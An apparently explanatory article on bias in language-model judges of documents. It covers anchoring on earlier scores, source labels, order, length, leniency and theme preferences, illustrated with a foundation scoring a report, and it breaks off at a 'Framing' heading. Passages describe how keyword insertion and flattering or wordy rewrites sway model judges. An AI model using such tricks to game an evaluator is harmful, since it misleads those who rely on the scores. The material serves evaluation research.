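# Bias in language-model assessments of documents: where it arises, how to test for it and how it reaches conclusions

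## What it means for a model's judgement of a document to be biased

A language model can score a report, an essay or a job application against a stated criterion, usually with a short explanation. The assessment is biased if a feature irrelevant to the criterion, such as a well-known author's name or a confident tone, consistently raises or consistently lowers the scores.

Suppose a foundation wants to know how far it can rely on a report about a reading programme in primary schools. A staff member pastes the report into a prompt that asks a language model to rate its "strength of evidence, 1 to 10" and justify the rating in two sentences. The model rates it 6. According to the justification, the comparison between pupils inside and outside the programme supports the main claim, but the sample is small and a fifth of the schools left before the final test. This is all true of the report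 and would be just as true if the cover page named another institute. The staff member cannot tell from the answer whether the score would still be 6 in that case.

A model in this role is called an assessing model here, though researchers usually call it an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model. By 2026 the practice has spread well beyond testing chatbots. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) describes learning software that increasingly leaves the scoring of student essays to language models. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) discusses peer review and the screening of research abstracts. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence tried model-written reviews of its submissions, and models are also used in hiring and grant-making. Research on the method is recent. When Zheng, Chiang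 and colleagues (2023) compared models' verdicts with people's in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they knew of no earlier systematic study.

### From a document to a score

The model receives the instructions and the report as one string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It builds its answer one token at a time, each time computing a probability for every token that could come next. Where the rating belongs, nearly all the probability falls on numerals, perhaps 20% on 5, 45% on 6, 30% on 7 and 5% on 8. Most software prints the most likely numeral, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and discards the probabilities themselves.

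Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the likeliest score with the probability-weighted average, which is 6.2 in the example. The average agreed with human preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also found that asking for an explanation before the score narrows the distribution. When GPT-4o scored texts one at a time on one of their test sets, the standard deviation fell from about 10% of the scale to about 4%. A narrow distribution around 6 may therefore be partly due to the format of the request.

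Anything in the string can affect these probabilities. The model receives the cover page and the results table as parts of that one string, and an instruction to ignore the cover page only adds more text to it.

The foundation could instead have shown the model two reports and asked which has the stronger evidence, or asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the report describes a comparison group. Scoring one document alone suits a decision with a fixed standard, though Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between documents. Comparing two documents picks those up, but it doesn't show whether either document is good, and comparing every pair among 100 reports takes 4,950 comparisons. In yes-or-no classification, bias appears as a difference in how often the model answers yes. For example, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) report in *Biases in the Blind Spot*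 that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion.

The same cue can have very different effects in these formats. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers, recorded which one a model preferred, and then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference reversed in about 35% of cases when the model compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when it scored each one separately. On other pairs, which the researchers built so that both answers followed the instructions equally well, separate scoring gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, while direct comparison produced a tie 2% to 7% of the time. All four assessing models were older open-weight models, so the exact rates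 may not apply to current ones.

A cue is unlikely to change the result of a comparison unless the documents are close. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models the log-odds that one candidate wins (the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) as the sum of the preference shared by a panel of models, each model's own leaning, the effect of the test condition, and noise. If a cue adds 0.5 to the log-odds, a candidate with a 50% chance of winning rises to 62%, but one with a 95% chance rises only to 97%. Rates from comparison studies are therefore a poor guide to an assessment like the foundation's, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that most definitions of bias in this literature came from comparison tasks.

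### A simple model of the score

For a document scored alone, one line is enough to make the idea of bias precise:

score = merit on the criterion + b × cue + noise

Merit is the score that the document deserves on the stated criterion. Nobody observes it directly, so in practice the judgements of competent people stand in for it. The cue is a feature of the document or the prompt that may affect the score. It can be binary, such as 1 if the cover page names a prestigious institute and 0 if it does not, or a quantity, such as the number of pages. The coefficient b is how many points the score changes when the cue increases by one unit and merit stays the same. Noise is the variation between repeated assessments of the same document, and it averages to zero. If the reading report deserves a 6, the institute's name adds 0.8 points and the noise in this run is −0.3, the score is 6.5.

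The equation includes merit because a gap between average scores does not establish a bias. Reports from prestigious institutes may score higher because they are better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem in testing whether models favour their own text. Its regression has the same parts as the equation above, with "the assessing model wrote this" as the cue and human ratings as the measure of quality. It adds a constant for how high each model's scores generally are and a slope for how closely they follow the human ones. In a simulated example with a slope of 0.8 and a bias of 0.25, two texts of equal quality, 0.5, receive 0.65 if the model wrote them and 0.40 if it did not. If the model's own texts were worse than its rivals', the bias would offset part of the difference and the averages could look alike. If they were better, the gap between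 averages would overstate the bias.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used real data, 5,364 texts each rated by three people, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own output down. So b is specific to a model and a cue, and it can be positive or negative.

Human ratings are one way to hold merit fixed. Another is to score the same document twice, changing only the cue. Subtracting one score from the other cancels merit, leaving b and the difference between the two noise terms.

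Whole-number scores make bias harder to measure. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models a rating as a continuous impression, centred on the document's quality with some noise, which a set of cut points converts into a score. Suppose that the cut points lie one point apart, that impressions spread evenly between them, and that a cue adds 0.3 to each impression. About three documents in ten then gain a full point, and the rest keep the same score. One unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that b is zero, and one changed score exaggerates the size of b.

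### When a shift is a fault

A nonzero b describes the model's behaviour, and whether it is a fault depends on the criterion. Suppose a rewrite from chatty into formal prose, with every figure and claim intact, raises the reading report's score by one point. If the criterion is how well the claims fit the evidence, the right score has not changed and the shift is a fault. If the criterion is whether the tone suits an official reader, the right score has changed, and a model that kept the same score would be wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use this contrast to argue that an edit can be irrelevant only relative to a criterion. The size of the edit does not determine its relevance either, because changing two words can alter what a claim covers and rewriting a whole paragraph may not.

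Whether the influence of an author's CV is a bias also depends on the criteria. Sajeva and Merialdo asked models to score research abstracts on ten criteria, from the clarity of the research question to grammar, and in some runs they added an invented CV of the first author to the prompt. None of the ten criteria concerns the author, so any consistent shift in scores that the CV causes is a bias by the terms of the prompt. In a grant competition with the criterion "ability of the team to carry out the project", the CV would be the main evidence, and the funder would be asking for better CVs to receive higher scores.

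Hedging is a harder case because it changes what a document claims. A report that says the programme "improves" reading needs more evidence than one that says it "may improve" reading. Chen and colleagues therefore leave hedges out of their list of harmless edits. Deleting hedges may change a document's merit as well as how confident it sounds, so a change in score is not enough to show a bias towards confidence.

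Loosely defined criteria can also make it unclear whether a judgement is biased. "Strength of evidence" could mean how well the report's design and data support its conclusions, in which case the institute's name is irrelevant. It could also mean how likely the conclusions are to be true, in which case a careful human reader might reasonably give some weight to the institute's record, especially if the report does not explain its methods. The same behaviour by the model would be a bias only under the first reading. Whoever writes the rubric, the set of criteria with a description of what earns each score, therefore has to choose between these meanings before a test can show whether the model is biased.

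So far, "bias" has been used descriptively, to mean a systematic shift. In ordinary speech the word usually also implies that the shift is unfair to somebody. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, blamed this double use for confusion in debates about when and how to respond to biased algorithms. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute a bias, and leave the question of whether it is improper to a later audit informed by the context. Philosophers disagree about whether the neutral sense is a separate one. Thomas Kelly, whose book on bias was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguishes a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which is a ground for criticism, from a departure from a mere standard of correctness, as with a weighted coin. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing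 the second sense. The dispute doesn't affect the score equation, but the difference between a systematic shift and an unfair one matters in practice. A model that adds half a point for bullet points has a descriptive bias, yet it wrongs no applicant if they all fill in the same bulleted form. Conversely, if a model faithfully applies the criterion "fluency of written English" to applications for a job that needs little writing, its b is zero for every irrelevant cue, but the criterion is unfair.

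### Noise, plain error and leniency

Of the other errors in scores, noise is the easiest to reduce. Averaging n independent runs divides its standard deviation by the square root of n, so sixteen runs cut it to a quarter. Averaging doesn't reduce the term b × cue, because it is the same in every run. Sunkavalli had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1000. Differences between repeats accounted for 7.8% of the variance in scores, and stable differences in how harshly the models marked accounted for 16.7%. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Much of the variation between repeats came from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software draws tokens. With temperature at zero, one model returned the same score every time, but this doesn't show that the score was right.

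Plain error is a mistake about a particular document, such as misreading a table and taking the share of schools for the share of pupils. The model may repeat the mistake when it assesses the document again, so it is not noise. Such errors are not tied to a cue, so over many documents they fall in both directions. The line between plain error and bias is provisional, because errors look scattered until someone finds what the affected documents have in common. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example of errors with a pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten yes-or-no elements each and misjudged only 4.7% of the elements. But it accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of those present, and 25 of its 85 errors came from 5 of the 130 checklist lines.

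A low b does not make a model a good assessor either, since a model that gives every report a 6 has no bias from any cue. Chen and colleagues tested seven models with both harmless edits and edits that changed how far a claim went beyond its evidence. At settings where the verdict stayed the same for about 95% of the harmless edits, it changed for only 32% of the others.

Zhu's model was lenient: it credited answers with about half an element too many on average. Leniency adds a constant to the equation:

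score = a + merit on the criterion + b × cue + noise

If a is the same for every document, it does not change the ranking, and a correlation with human scores cannot detect it. The twelve models Sunkavalli tested all correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the most generous model's average was 30 points above the human average and the harshest model's was 189 below. The constant matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With the mark at 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from one harsh model, Amazon's Nova Lite. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct the model's average cut that share to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing on their human scores. These threshold figures are exploratory and come from a single-author preprint, and the human scores come from practice platforms that do not identify their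 markers, so the figures show only roughly how large the problem is.

The constant is also meaningful only relative to a standard. *CyclicJudge* (2026) defines each model's offset relative to the average of a panel of models, so the offsets don't capture any leniency that the whole panel shares.

Leniency is not always uniform, either. Sunkavalli found the models harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of four sets of American essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Even a uniform offset can become a bias if the assessing model changes partway through a job. On the Brazilian essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an examiner marked the spring essays with the older version and the autumn essays with the newer one, writing would appear to decline steeply, and the date of submission would be the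 cue for the bias.

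## How wording, source labels, order and earlier scores shift the result

Besides the version of the assessing model, other things outside the document can influence a score. Whoever runs the assessment words the instruction, picks the scale, decides whether to leave the author's name in, puts one document first in a comparison and may include an earlier score in the prompt. These cues are the easiest for the foundation to control, because its staff can change them without changing the reading report.

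### Instructions and rating scales

Adding a few words about severity to a prompt can lower the scores a model gives, though not on every criterion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post, Overton had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rate the explanations four language models gave when classifying 400 texts as positive, neutral or negative. It used nine criteria with five levels each. The first prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, yet the average coherence scores were between 4.84 and 4.89. Overton then added three reminders to act as a harsh but fair evaluator. Average coherence fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points for three of the models and by 1.2 for the fourth, while relevance stayed at 5.0 for nearly all of them.

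So the harsher wording lowered some scores more than others. On coherence, four models had nearly tied, but the harsher wording put one of them, GPT-OSS itself, clearly last. Overton had no human ratings to compare with, so it is unclear which set of scores was more accurate. The harsh prompt spread the scores out more, but widely spread scores can also be wrong.

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) examines leniency and clustering near the midpoint of the scale, two habits familiar from staff appraisals. It tests a single model, GPT-5-mini, in three settings with increasingly clear standards.

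In the first setting, the model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies from 1, "Unsatisfactory", to 5, "Outstanding". The prompt gave only the names of the executive and the company. About 60% of the executives received a 3, and hardly any received a 1. A second prompt defined each rating as a fifth of the group, so 20% of the executives should have received a 1. The model gave 0.2% of them a 1 and 3.4% a 2. When it rated executives five at a time under the same definitions, the share of 1s rose only to 0.8%. The ratings spread out, but mostly upwards, and the average increased.

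For the second setting, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write short job applications at five levels of quality, and had a separate instance rate them without knowing the intended level. On the ordinary scale, applications written to be in the bottom fifth mostly received a 2 or a 3. When the model saw five applications at once and the ratings were defined as fifths, it put about 20% of them in each category, as intended. On the ordinary scale, the average gap between the rating and the intended level was 0.75 points for applications rated singly, and 0.24 points smaller for those rated in fives. Defining the ratings as fifths made the distribution of scores look much better but had almost no effect on that gap. The intended level is a rough standard, because it assumes that the model can write a mediocre application on request.

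The third setting had an objective standard. Workers in an earlier experiment had typed out text from hard-to-read images, ten to a page. The prompt gave the number of images a worker got right on one page, along with the average and spread for all 780 workers. On the ordinary scale, 56.5% of the ratings were still 3s. The prompt showed how a worker compared with the others but not how good a worker had to be to "exceed expectations". Once the prompt defined the ratings as fifths of the workers, leniency and clustering both disappeared, even though the model rated one worker at a time.

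Rilke and Sliwka also asked for an estimate of each worker's score across all ten pages. The model's average error was about 9 points smaller, on a 100-point scale, than that of people with the same information. Human raters gave ratings nearly 10 points higher when they knew that the rating would set the worker's bonus, whereas GPT-5-mini's ratings stayed practically the same.

The combination of a defined scale and facts about normal performance helped in the third setting. The foundation's prompt, "strength of evidence, 1 to 10", provides neither, so a 6 may be little more than the model's default. Unlike leniency, clustering narrows the score gaps between reports of different merit, so weak reports gain and strong ones lose. Rating reports in batches counteracts this, but each report's score may then depend on which others are in the batch.

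### Source labels

*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) measures the effect of source labels in 192,000 assessments. It appeared in *Science Advances* in November 2025, and the detailed figures used here come from the May 2025 preprint.

The study tested OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccination mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with all the statements from 0 to 1 under ten conditions. In one condition, the prompt named no source. In the others, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

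When the source was hidden, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Labelling the source as "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner's fell most, by 6.2 percentage points over the whole set. On Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza combined, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini, though Mistral's fall was not statistically significant.

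The models' explanations suggest how this happens. DeepSeek Reasoner rated one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. Grok 2's rating of a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to an American. Germani and Spitale therefore think the models infer what someone from that country would believe and mark the statement down for departing from it, and they doubt that the cause is hostility towards a nationality. The exceptions fit this account reasonably well. There was no visible effect on environmental topics, and DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about Gaza when they were attributed to a person from China.

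If that is right, the coefficient b for a source label depends on the document's content. A foundation that tested an institute's name on an uncontroversial report could find no effect, even if the name had a large effect on the assessment of a report with an unexpected conclusion.

It is less clear how far the numbers apply to assessments of quality. The prompt asked how much the model agreed with a statement, which is a looser question than how well a study supports its claims and could almost be read as a request to adopt somebody's point of view. Agreement was also so high to begin with that a label had much more room to lower it than to raise it. Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model had less effect than this, changing the average by less than one point for each of the four models tested.

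Sajeva and Merialdo's experiments, which used invented CVs and ten quality criteria, are closer to the foundation's problem. The researchers paired each of 500 abstracts from five fields with both an impressive and an undistinguished CV, and named a famous researcher as first author of another 1,000. Undistinguished CVs lowered scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them. Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the four models, was generally the least affected. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more susceptible because they contain more information about authors and institutions, but say the cause is not yet understood.

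The size of these shifts is hard to interpret. Many abstracts already had the top mark on several criteria, so their scores on those criteria could not rise. In their detailed analysis, the two researchers therefore looked for increases only among the lowest-scoring tenth and for decreases only among the highest-scoring tenth. But abstracts picked for an extreme first score tend to move back towards the average when anything in the prompt changes, even something neutral. The researchers did not test a neutral CV, which would have shown how much of the shift came from this. Comparing the impressive and undistinguished CVs directly, across all 500 abstracts, would have avoided the problem.

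A description of the author can also change the comments. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mei Tan and Lena Phalen at Stanford University asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade pupils. The prompts first gave no information about the writer, then a randomly assigned description, and finally only a name that suggested a gender or race. One essay received advice to address counterarguments when the prompt described a high achiever, but only spelling corrections and a rewritten sentence when it described a struggling writer. Pupils described as Latino received comments about capital letters and family responsibilities, while those described as white received requests for more evidence.

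Tan and Phalen studied feedback, not scores, and Sparks gives examples without saying how frequent they were. A teacher might also want some tailoring to the pupil. But if the criterion is the quality of the argument, a model that stops mentioning missing evidence because of who wrote the essay has given a biased assessment, whatever score it gives.

### Order and length

The order in which a prompt presents two documents can change a model's verdict. Zheng and colleagues measured this effect in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then showed each pair to an assessing model in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

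Claude's preference was partly for a label. The prompt called the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and when the researchers swapped these names, the share of consistent verdicts rose to 56%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. When the two answers were identical, all three models correctly declared a tie.

Even when a model scores one document at a time, the order and labels of the options on the scale can affect the result. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran five large experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged how similar things were. They tested every combination of option order, option labels, question framing and whether the model had to justify its answer. All four factors affected every model's answers, and GPT-4 was not consistently better than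 GPT-3. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not help, and using unusual labels helped only partly.

Zheng and colleagues also tested length, on a much smaller scale. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that each answer made the list's points twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. This shows that repetition alone could make some models prefer an answer, but 23 examples of one crude kind of padding don't support a much broader conclusion.

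A year later Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, included order and length in CALM, an automated test for twelve types of bias. CALM uses a model to rewrite an answer, or adds a sentence to the prompt, and checks whether the assessing model's verdict stays the same, as it should. Several of the added sentences are irrelevant to the answer's content, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the two answers, or a remark that an answer's author loves pasta. The researchers tested six models on 150 to 500 items per bias. The more advanced models did well overall but showed substantial biases on particular tasks.

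Ten of the twelve tests in CALM used comparisons, so they have limited relevance to the foundation's report. Interpreting the rates also requires knowing how often the same model gives conflicting answers to an unchanged prompt.

The models in these two older studies are no longer current, so the exact rates are out of date, but the underlying weaknesses lasted longer. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was still affected by order. In 2025, Tripathi and colleagues found that wordier rewrites were among the changes that reversed comparisons by the open-weight models they tested.

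### Earlier scores

Many assessments follow an earlier one, as when an applicant revises a rejected proposal or one model checks another's classifications, and the earlier result often stays in the prompt as a record. Anchoring is psychologists' term for the influence of a previously seen number on a later estimate. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

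Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score has a similar effect on assessing models. They prepared 20 decent but unexceptional texts: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it added that the text was a revision. In the third, it also gave the attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and just under 4. The texts were the same in all three conditions, and the models produced 185,271 valid assessments.

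The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Assessing model | Change in average score (scale 0 to 5) | Change in share of passes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
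| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The fall in the average score is statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and the two increases in passes at the bottom of the table could be due to chance. Gemma's average hardly changed, yet it passed noticeably fewer texts because many of its scores were close to the pass mark. Averaged over the eight models, scores fell by about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

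It is unclear whether the models responded to the value of the earlier score or only to the fact that one was recorded. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The probability that its rating began with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero. For one summary, however, the same model's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of earlier score, which is classic anchoring. The third condition also mentioned the attempt number, so Kapetanovic and colleagues do not attribute the whole shift to the score. They also tested no earlier scores above the pass mark, so it remains unknown whether a high score would inflate the next assessment.

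People usually ask for a second assessment to get an independent one. If the second score depends on the first, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Lowering the score could still be defended as reasonable, because the prompt did not reveal that the earlier scores were random, and a genuine earlier score is some evidence of merit. A human reviewer who learned that a colleague had given a draft 2 out of 5 might also look harder for faults.

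A second experiment found that GPT-4.1 classified messages less accurately when the prompt included an incorrect earlier label. It used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had sorted the messages into three categories, which served as the correct answers. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it classified the messages without the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

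Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies: a warning to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers, and an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. Neither helped on the one summary they used to test the effect of an earlier score, which lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points without a remedy, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. The warning did work for the same model on messages with a planted wrong label, where accuracy was 74.4% with and without the label. With step-by-step analysis, the label still reduced accuracy by 5.5 points, and overall accuracy was lower than with the plain prompt.

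### Ranking the cues

The evidence is strongest for earlier scores. The researchers assigned them at random, left the texts unchanged, used fairly recent models and, for the messages, showed that accuracy fell. Order comes second. Swapping two documents changes nothing else, and separate teams have found an effect, though mostly with models that few people still use. Source labels are third, because the largest experiment measured agreement with opinions and the one on research abstracts has the selection problem described above. Leniency and midpoint clustering come next, with careful experiments on one model. The evidence on length is weaker, and the evidence on severe wording is the weakest because it comes from a single assessing model with no human standard.

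Earlier scores are also the easiest to remove, since the staff can leave them out of the prompt. A source label is nearly as easy to remove if it appears only on the cover page. But an institute's name may also appear in the acknowledgements and in references to its previous work, and assessing a criterion about the team's ability would require the name. Running a text both with and without its source, as suggested in a press release on the German news service idw about Germani and Spitale's study, would at least show whether the label matters for that document.

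The reports in a comparison have to appear in some order, so the foundation can run every comparison both ways, which doubles the number of runs. Every prompt also has some degree of severity, and the most the foundation can do is use the same wording for every report and describe what a weak, typical and strong one looks like. Length is the hardest to deal with, because cutting a long report may remove evidence along with the padding. A page limit announced before anyone starts writing avoids that, but it doesn't help with reports that have already arrived.

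## Preferences for certain themes, framings and conclusions

The foundation's staff can leave an earlier score out of the prompt and can often remove the institute's name, but the model can't assess the reading report without its subject, its conclusion and the way it presents its results. These features are also hard to separate from merit. For example, a report that admits more limitations may simply have more of them. The staff can test the effect of a source label by changing the cover page. To test whether the theme affects the assessment, they need a second study that has a different theme and is just as good as the first.

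### Theme

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated academic peer review to see which papers a model would favour. Two DeepSeek models used keywords from 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to write 100 more papers on the same topics. The models searched the literature, chose an idea and designed experiments, but they predicted the results instead of running the experiments. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed all 200 papers in the roles of three reviewers and an area chair, who sums up the reviews. A paper passed if its seven scores averaged at least 6 out of 10. To check the review system, the researchers ran it on another 100 submissions, half of which the conference had accepted. Its decisions matched the conference's in 73.7% of cases, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the human scores.

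Many of the low-scoring human-written papers dealt with problems such as bias, risk and attacks on models. Li and colleagues counted negative words in each abstract, such as "risk", "bias", "limitation" and "harmful". Human-written papers with more of these words in their abstracts tended to score lower. The researchers conclude that model reviewers undervalue research on negative topics.

The finding is a correlation and could have other explanations. Nobody assigned the themes at random, so the papers on bias and risk may have differed from the rest in novelty, type of contribution or quality. The word list also includes "gap", "challenging", "sparsity" and "performance drop", which can appear in a paper on any theme, and a paper that reports a drop in performance may have weak results. Among the model-written papers, scores instead rose with the number of negative words. The researchers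 point out that the abstracts of these papers stayed positive in tone however many such words they contained. If tone explains the difference, the scores depend more on how a topic is framed than on the topic itself.

The simulation also gave rejected papers up to five rounds of revision, guided by the model's reviews. All the model-written papers had passed after two rounds, but 5% of the human-written papers still failed after five. The model's verdict on these was not far from the human one, since the real reviewers had given them only about 5 out of 10 and the conference had accepted one. The researchers nevertheless describe them as work that human experts valued.

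A controlled experiment would vary theme and wording separately. Suppose one study measures how accurately a reading test ranks pupils. A second study, with the same sample, design and effect size, measures how much the test disadvantages bilingual pupils. Each study needs one version that uses words such as "flaw" and "risk" and another that states the same facts neutrally. Comparing a model's scores for the two studies in the same wording estimates the effect of theme, and comparing its scores for the two versions of one study estimates the effect of framing. People who don't know the experiment's purpose would have to confirm that all four versions deserve the same score. Any one pair of subjects may also differ in importance, so the experiment would need many pairs.

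A larger comparison points in the opposite direction. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. The model's ratings averaged 6.86, against 5.70 for the human reviewers. Among the ICLR papers, this gap was wider in the track on social aspects of machine learning than in tracks such as reinforcement learning. The social-aspects track probably includes many papers on bias and harm. The gap was also wide in theory and optimisation.

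Both results could be true, because Li and colleagues compared papers on the model's scores alone, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared the model with human reviewers, who have biases of their own. The gap between tracks could also be unrelated to theme. GPT-5-mini gave most papers between 5 and 8, so on average it rated papers with a human average of 3.5 about 2.5 points higher than the reviewers did, and those with a human average of 7.5 slightly lower. Any track with many low human ratings would show a wide gap for this reason alone.

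The reviews in the second study differed in content as well as generosity. Zhu and colleagues sorted every strength and weakness into eight categories, and four of these account for most of the difference.

| Subject of the comment | Strengths: human reviewers | Strengths: GPT-5-mini | Weaknesses: human reviewers | Weaknesses: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the study design | 29% | 17% | under 5% | under 5% |
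| Rigour of the empirical evaluation | 29% | 40% | not given | not given |
| Technical implementation | 11% | 16% | 24% | 31% |
| Clarity of presentation | 15% | 5% | 24% | 5% |

People complained about unclear writing almost five times as often as the model did. The researchers suggest that the model can interpret unclear text more easily than people can. They also suggest that it agrees with people more on technical papers than on papers about social questions because it can compare technical results with benchmarks, while social questions require value judgements. The percentages count comments, though, and a reviewer can mention something often without giving it much weight in the rating.

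#### Artificial intelligence as a theme

The best-controlled evidence on theme preferences concerns artificial intelligence, though it comes from estimates and advice, not document scoring. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It paired 495 AI-related jobs with other jobs that matched them in occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. Each model estimated the salary from a short description of each job, once with its own title and once with the other job's title and all other details unchanged.

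The AI-related title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%. Some increase is reasonable, because the AI jobs in these pairs did pay more, but the real difference was 2.7%, which leaves an excess of about 7% (1.102 / 1.027). The swap replaced the whole title, so it may have changed other things that a title implies, such as seniority. This is still a much stronger test of theme than counting negative words, because it kept the other details fixed and compared the estimates with real salaries.

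The same eleven models estimated how many degrees and certificates university programmes had awarded in a given year. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for matched programmes in neighbouring computing subjects (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). Because the comparison was with other computing subjects, a general bias towards technology is a less likely explanation. The difference fell to 15% among programmes that had a record for the previous year.

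In a third experiment, the models gave open-ended advice on investments, careers, fields of study and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of their lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. Trabelsi and colleagues don't call this a bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear, and their prompts asked for the options that were "best" or "most promising" at the moment.

When a foundation asks a model to rate the "likely impact" of grant proposals, it is requesting something similar to these estimates. If the pattern carries over, the model would score a proposal for an "AI reading tutor" higher than the same proposal for a "computer-based reading tutor". A rating of "strength of evidence" is less similar to anything the researchers tested.

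#### Words from the question

Models can also mistake matching words for relevance. Search-engine researchers often use models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query. The ADM+S Centre's *Research reveals potential bias in Large Language Models’ text relevance assessments* (2025) describes a study led by Marwah Alaofi, a doctoral student at the Australian research centre. Some of the models she tested agreed with human assessors about as well as people agree with each other, but they were more likely to call a passage relevant than the assessors were. They often did so merely because the passage contained the query's words, even when it was random text. Their "not relevant" labels were generally reliable.

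According to Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Alaofi's team inserted the query's words at random positions in irrelevant documents, and most of the models were susceptible to some degree. The insertions change the cue without adding relevant content, so this is a sound way to test judgements of relevance. The experiment doesn't show whether the reading report would score higher for "strength of evidence" if it repeated the phrase "strong evidence", but the foundation could easily check.

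### Framing

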